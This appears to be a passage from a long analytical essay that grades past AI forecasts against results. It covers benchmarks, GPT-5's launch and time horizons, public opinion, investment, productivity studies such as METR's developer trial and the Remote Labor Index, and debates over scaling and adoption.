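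| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
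| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Forecasters who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

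Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the forecast would still have been too low with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, which would give at most $19 billion, but it actually grew 4.8-fold.

### Predictions that came too early

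Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known overestimate in 2016, when he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country still has a shortage.

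In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. The Ledger also counts this as a miss. But by December 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. The prediction was clearly too early, but it no longer looks absurd inside those companies. "Most" may be well short of 90%, and programmers elsewhere don't necessarily use AI as heavily.

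Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger grades this as another miss for 2025. A year later, the forecast was true of at least one company, Anthropic, where METR credits AI with most of the recent doubling in the pace of model improvement.

By September 2026 the Ledger had settled five predictions and found only one correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction about Olympiad gold. The Ledger deliberately picks the loudest claims, so its success rate cannot be compared with a survey's median. Todd's broader review finds company leaders only slightly too optimistic: what they said would happen in six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

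Sceptics have made dated predictions that underestimated AI progress. In a 2025 podcast, the forecaster Nate Silver said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen's estimate was much closer. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled forecasters on the institute's own test (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a separate competition that summer, ten professionals still beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

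### Ability, adoption and replacement

People often say that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how fast the world will adopt it. The first claim mostly holds, with exceptions including the altered images in 2022 and SWE-bench Verified in 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, was also too optimistic overall, since Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace.

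These results suggest that forecasters also underestimated adoption. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would earn only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The overestimates were mainly about the effects of adoption, such as AI replacing whole occupations or becoming a leading public worry. A hospital can buy software that reads scans and still hire more radiologists, because the software does only part of the job and demand for scans may grow. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on total employment by now.

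### Compute, data or methods

Few forecasters explained their numbers in enough detail to show which cause of progress they had misjudged. Steinhardt, whose table is the clearest case, forgot that newer models would also learn from more text and underestimated the gains from their larger size. Todd instead misjudged methods and how much developers could gain by scaling up reinforcement learning. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that came with reasoning models would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

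Claude's abilities exceeded most forecasts, even though outsiders had overestimated the compute used to train it. Recent forecasters must therefore have underestimated how much developers could get from a given training run, and there is little sign that they went wrong by expecting too little compute. We can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the gain came from better algorithms or better data.

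Forecasters can also misread the scores themselves. Todd admits to having overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to use the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On FrontierMath, the rise from 2% to 40.7% during 2025 multiplied the odds by about 34. At the same rate, nine more months would multiply them by

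34^0.75 ≈ 14

and give a score of about 91%, close to the actual 94% in September 2026. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would have given only 70%.

But this success is partly luck. OpenAI's o3 scored 24% in December 2024, just after AI Digest set its starting figure of 2%. Starting from 24%, the same calculation gives only 55% for September 2026, so a forecaster who chose a sensible scale could still have been far too low.

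### How much a score can overstate ability

If the scores were inflated, the forecasters were less wrong than they seem. One possible cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training text. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured it by writing new school arithmetic problems to match those in a popular public test. They report in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) that some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little difference.

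Contamination cannot explain the Olympiad result, because the organisers set new problems each year. It also cannot explain the Riemann proof, because there was no known answer to memorise.

Developers can also train directly for a benchmark. Before GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MATH, researchers trained it on its own correct solutions to similar problems, mainly to make the format consistent. Steinhardt credits this step with about 8 of the 18 points gained. Some of those 8 points may reflect a real improvement in mathematics, but that improvement won't necessarily carry over to other work. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, the best model fell short of the forecast.

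Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, have risen quickly. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in the paper that introduced it in January 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

Those two figures exaggerate the improvement somewhat. The exam's makers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which kept the first scores low. Tools can also raise scores a lot. On MATH, GPT-4 reached 84.3% in 2023 when it could run code, nearly 15 points above the record without tools. A model that can search the web may also find some of the exam's answers there.

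The makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the test in October 2026, so errors in the original questions probably explain little of the rise.

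## GPT-5 and expectations of AI at work

Unlike the forecasters in these contests, most people never attach a number and a date to what they expect of AI, and company announcements help shape their expectations. By one long-running measure, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, improved on GPT-4 at about the same yearly rate as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Many commentators nonetheless concluded when it came out that OpenAI had oversold AI.

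### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people expected the next version that November, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In December 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the GPT-5 project was stretching the company's computing capacity. OpenAI then offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap, and in April 2025 it postponed GPT-5 again and released the reasoning model o3, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*.

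Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, kept raising expectations for GPT-5. He had called GPT-4 the dumbest model its users would ever have to use again, Windows Central reports. About two weeks before the launch, he said on a podcast that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he didn't understand, and that he "felt useless relative to the AI", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions* (2025). At a launch briefing covered in the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any topic.

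The name GPT-5 also raised expectations, because OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number version than for the one before, and users had noticed the difference each time. William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, said that every step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump but GPT-5 was not noticeably better. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports this as the core of the complaint.

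### A broken switch and a colder tone

Users quickly posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 is a group of quick models and reasoning models, and a program called a router chooses which one answers. The router broke for part of a day and sent some hard questions to the quick models. Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

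OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, o3 and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmer tone, and one wrote that they had lost their only friend overnight. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, and Altman told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

These complaints are little evidence of what the model could do when it worked properly. Other critics questioned its abilities. The BBC's AI correspondent, who tried GPT-5 before the launch, found it more an evolution than a revolution, and Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

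### A large step from GPT-4 and a small one from o3

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) compares GPT-5 with o3 and with GPT-4.1, a much-improved successor to GPT-4 that does not reason before answering.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
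| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.4% | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| FActScore (errors in factual answers, lower is better) | 6.7% | 23.5% | 2.8% |

On the first four tests, o3 had already achieved between 71% and 88% of the gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. On factual accuracy, however, o3 was worse than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 made far fewer errors than either. Wildeford notes in *GPT-5* that the model was about level with Google's and xAI's models on GPQA and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

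METR's time horizon allows comparison over a longer period. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports results on an older and a newer set of tasks.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tasks | 5.4 minutes | 94 minutes | 138 minutes |
| Newer tasks | 3.5 minutes | 121 minutes | 214 minutes |

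On the newer tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was 61 times as long as GPT-4's but only 1.8 times as long as o3's. The first step sounds enormous and the second modest, but the underlying rates of growth are nearly the same. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4 and 113 days after o3, so the time horizon doubled about every

877 / log₂(214 / 3.5) ≈ 148 days

since GPT-4, and every

113 / log₂(214 / 121) ≈ 137 days

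since o3. Both figures are close to the 131 days that METR found for leading models since 2023. The step from o3 is less certain, because METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes and overlaps with o3's.

Epoch AI also compared GPT-5 with the previous generation, using the older tasks. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The first gain took about 34 months and the second 29, so the time horizon grew roughly 3.5-fold a year in the first period and 3.8-fold a year in the second.

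GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. From February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, and a typical model kept it for about seven weeks. People who followed every release had already seen most of GPT-5's improvement before its release. People who used ChatGPT only for everyday questions may have noticed little improvement, because GPT-4o already answered many of those well and GPT-5 improved most at programming and other hard tasks.

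### Less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor.

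The likely reason is that reinforcement learning had become a cheaper way to improve a model. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance at about a ninth of the total cost.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests this would have needed more experiments and training tasks than the company had time for, because Anthropic's models were ahead in programming. GPT-5's low compute figure also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

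GPT-5 was a poor test of whether a much larger model would have been much better, because OpenAI had not built one. GPT-4.5 was a fairer test because it used more training compute than the previous GPT model.

### What the public expects

People who call AI overhyped often don't say whose expectations they think are too high. The general public's expectations seem unlikely to be too high. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) of the Pew Research Center compared the views of a representative sample of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. Most of the questions in the table are about the next 20 years.

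| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |

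The public expects much less benefit and more job losses overall than the experts do. The experts were authors and speakers at AI conferences, so they may be unusually hopeful about the field they chose.

People may expect AI to be harmful because it is powerful or because it does its job badly, so these answers don't show how capable they expect it to become. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) tests this more directly, and found that experts predict much faster progress than the public but slower progress than the leaders of AI companies. The public therefore expects less from the technology than experts do, but more damage to employment. These views are compatible if people think employers will replace staff with a cheap machine even when it does the work less well.

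Public opinion of AI has hardly moved since Pew surveyed it in August 2024, a year before GPT-5. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years.

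About two-thirds of the adults in that February 2026 survey thought AI was advancing too fast, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% and 8%. About a fifth of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, which may explain some of the difference. One would not expect either result from people who had concluded that AI was stalling.

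### What investors are paying for

Investors have put money behind much higher expectations. At the dinner where he apologised for GPT-5's launch, Altman agreed that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI" and said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers, according to Roytburg.

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The 2026 plans that Fortune lists for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion spent in 2025.

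If everything bought with the $740 billion lasted five years, the four companies would have to earn back about $150 billion a year before paying for electricity or making any profit. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. This comparison is incomplete because OpenAI and others have revenue too, the four companies also use data centers for other work, and buildings last much longer than chips. Still, the figures show that a profit depends on further fast growth.

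AI companies' revenue has grown very fast so far, and most forecasters underestimated it in 2025. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, but even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, or 13 years of revenue at the latest rate. Investors' expectations may prove too high if growth slows much further before AI companies have paid for the equipment.

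### The study behind "95% of AI pilots fail"

The most quoted evidence of inflated expectations at ordinary firms appeared in the same month as GPT-5. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at MIT, reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many news reports turned this into a claim that 95% of pilot projects fail.

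The team reviewed more than 300 publicly described AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences. It reported that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use.

The 5% is therefore a share of all the organisations, most of which never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was

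5 / 20 = 25%

A failure rate of three in four is still high, but well below 95%. The definition of success was also strict, because users or executives had to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A project that saved some time without a visible effect on the accounts could count as a failure.

General-purpose chatbots did much better in the same report, where 40% of organisations had put them into use. Employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for work, whether or not their employer had bought any. The sample was not representative, and the team relied on what people told it instead of company accounts. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it has an interest in the report's conclusion that firms need such systems. The study is reasonable evidence that many firms struggled to build their own AI tools in early 2025, but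 it can't support a precise failure rate.

### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of what AI did for people at work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR study of 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of about five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

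| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning researchers | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the programmers thought it had taken 80. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain than a newcomer would. They also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its work.

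The trial covers 16 people, one kind of work and models that are now almost two years old. Its most lasting lesson is that people can misjudge whether AI helps or hurts their productivity, even after doing the work themselves. In Pew's February 2026 survey, about 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, but such answers can't show that people got more done. The same doubt applies to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

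METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Among programmers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

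These results are compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the speedup from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to be randomly assigned to do them without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the experiment missed its largest benefits. METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data too weak to estimate by how much.

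### Freelance projects done by AI alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures what AI agents can deliver without a human partner. It uses 240 projects that professional freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer about 29 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

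In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects. GPT-5, which Altman had compared to a PhD-level expert, succeeded on 1.7%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A simple calculation shows why early agents could be impressive and still have almost no economic value. Suppose that briefing an agent and checking its work takes a client 2 hours per project, and that each success saves 29 hours of a freelancer's time. Over 100 projects, the client spends 200 hours. At a success rate of 2.5%, the agent saves about 73 hours, so using it wastes time. At 41.3%, it saves about 1,200 hours. The break-even point is

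2 / 29 ≈ 7%

so in this invented example, AI went from useless to very useful in 13 months. The real break-even point varies with the job. Bad work is harder to detect in some fields than in others, and a client may lose more from accepting a flawed design than from paying a freelancer.

The index also leaves out work that involves talking with a client or working in a team, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers. The best model still fails on most of the projects.

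### The effect on the US economy

The national figures show little benefit from using AI so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history because most of the money goes on imports. GDP counts only domestic production, so when a US company buys a chip made in Taiwan, economists add the purchase to investment and subtract the same amount as an import.

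Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the extra spending by shareholders made richer by the stock market boom. Roughly half of the gain therefore comes from investors' expectations and could disappear if share prices fell. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

A gain that is still confined to a few occupations or companies may not show up in national statistics. The models that made freelance work worthwhile in the calculation above are only months old, so their effects could hardly show up there yet. But anyone who expected AI to transform the economy by 2026 was wrong.

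### The case that scaling is running out

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks learn patterns from their training examples and fail on cases that differ too much from them. He thinks more data and compute let the networks handle more cases but don't eliminate these failures, and that reliable AI will need other components, such as explicit rules and models of the world. GPT-5 seemed to confirm this, because it still made elementary mistakes after years of work. Marcus wrote that no honest person could still believe pure scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most work.

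In the more measured *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere's research lab, argues that the link between training compute and ability is loose and getting looser. Better data, better methods and more computation when a model is used are, in Hooker's view, now more efficient ways to improve AI than building larger models. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller ones, including Llama 3 8B, have outperformed. Llama 3 8B also used less training compute, only about a fifth of Falcon's by the 6ND rule.

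OpenAI's executives rejected the idea of a limit. Axios reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said there was no reason to believe in "any kind of diminishing return on pre-training". Taken literally, this is wrong, because every scaling law in this field describes diminishing returns. Lightcap could more reasonably have claimed that the loss was still falling along the expected curve.

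Later evidence supports part of the critics' case and fits Hooker's argument well. OpenAI got GPT-5's improvement mainly from reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But pretraining loss fell at both companies in 2026, so scaling still helped. Companies also need a great deal of compute to find better methods and run reinforcement learning.

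Marcus's narrow claim about pure scaling has not been disproved, partly because nobody now relies on pure scaling. The systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 combined large networks with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and, for the Riemann hypothesis, proof-checking programs that follow explicit rules. Marcus's predictions about what such systems would achieve were much less accurate. He dismissed the forecast of major mathematical breakthroughs as fantasy, and they happened about a year later.

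### The case that institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly but argue that its effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital or a court has to decide who is responsible for errors, retrain its staff and change its procedures before a better model makes much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares this with electric motors, which brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

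They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a program can check and open-ended work. If that gap persists, high scores in mathematics and programming will be a poor guide to how well AI can do most jobs.

The small productivity gains in Furman's data and the failed projects in the MIT report both fit this argument. The Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months even though its projects are open-ended and need human judges. AI still does worse on this open-ended work than on FrontierMath's very hard mathematics problems, where the best score was already 94%.

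Some organisations have also changed quickly. AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which could not have happened if customers had needed a decade to adapt. The organisations that changed quickly are mostly software companies and other firms whose work is already digital and that have few rules to change. Slower institutions can therefore hold back AI's average effect for years while a few industries change within months, so forecasts based on one group will be misleading for the other.

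### The case that the public still underestimates AI

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* calls the pessimistic interpretation of GPT-5 a case of "expectations shaping reality". It argues that most people judge AI by a chatbot's quick replies, while the largest gains are in long programming tasks, mathematics and science, which few people can assess. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of US adults did not use chatbots at all in February 2026, so many people judge AI with no direct experience of it.

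The evidence supports this for AI's abilities. The public expected slower progress than experts did, and the experts' forecasts were mostly too low. GPT-5's time horizon was on trend when critics said progress had stalled, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has since increased more than sixteenfold.

The same evidence points the other way on AI's effects. Most of the public expects AI to reduce the number of jobs, but it has had little effect on total employment so far. Pew asked about the next 20 years, so it is too early to call that expectation wrong. People may also have good reasons for pessimism that are unrelated to what the models can do. In the 2026 Pew survey, about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A more accurate view of the models' abilities might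 well increase those worries.
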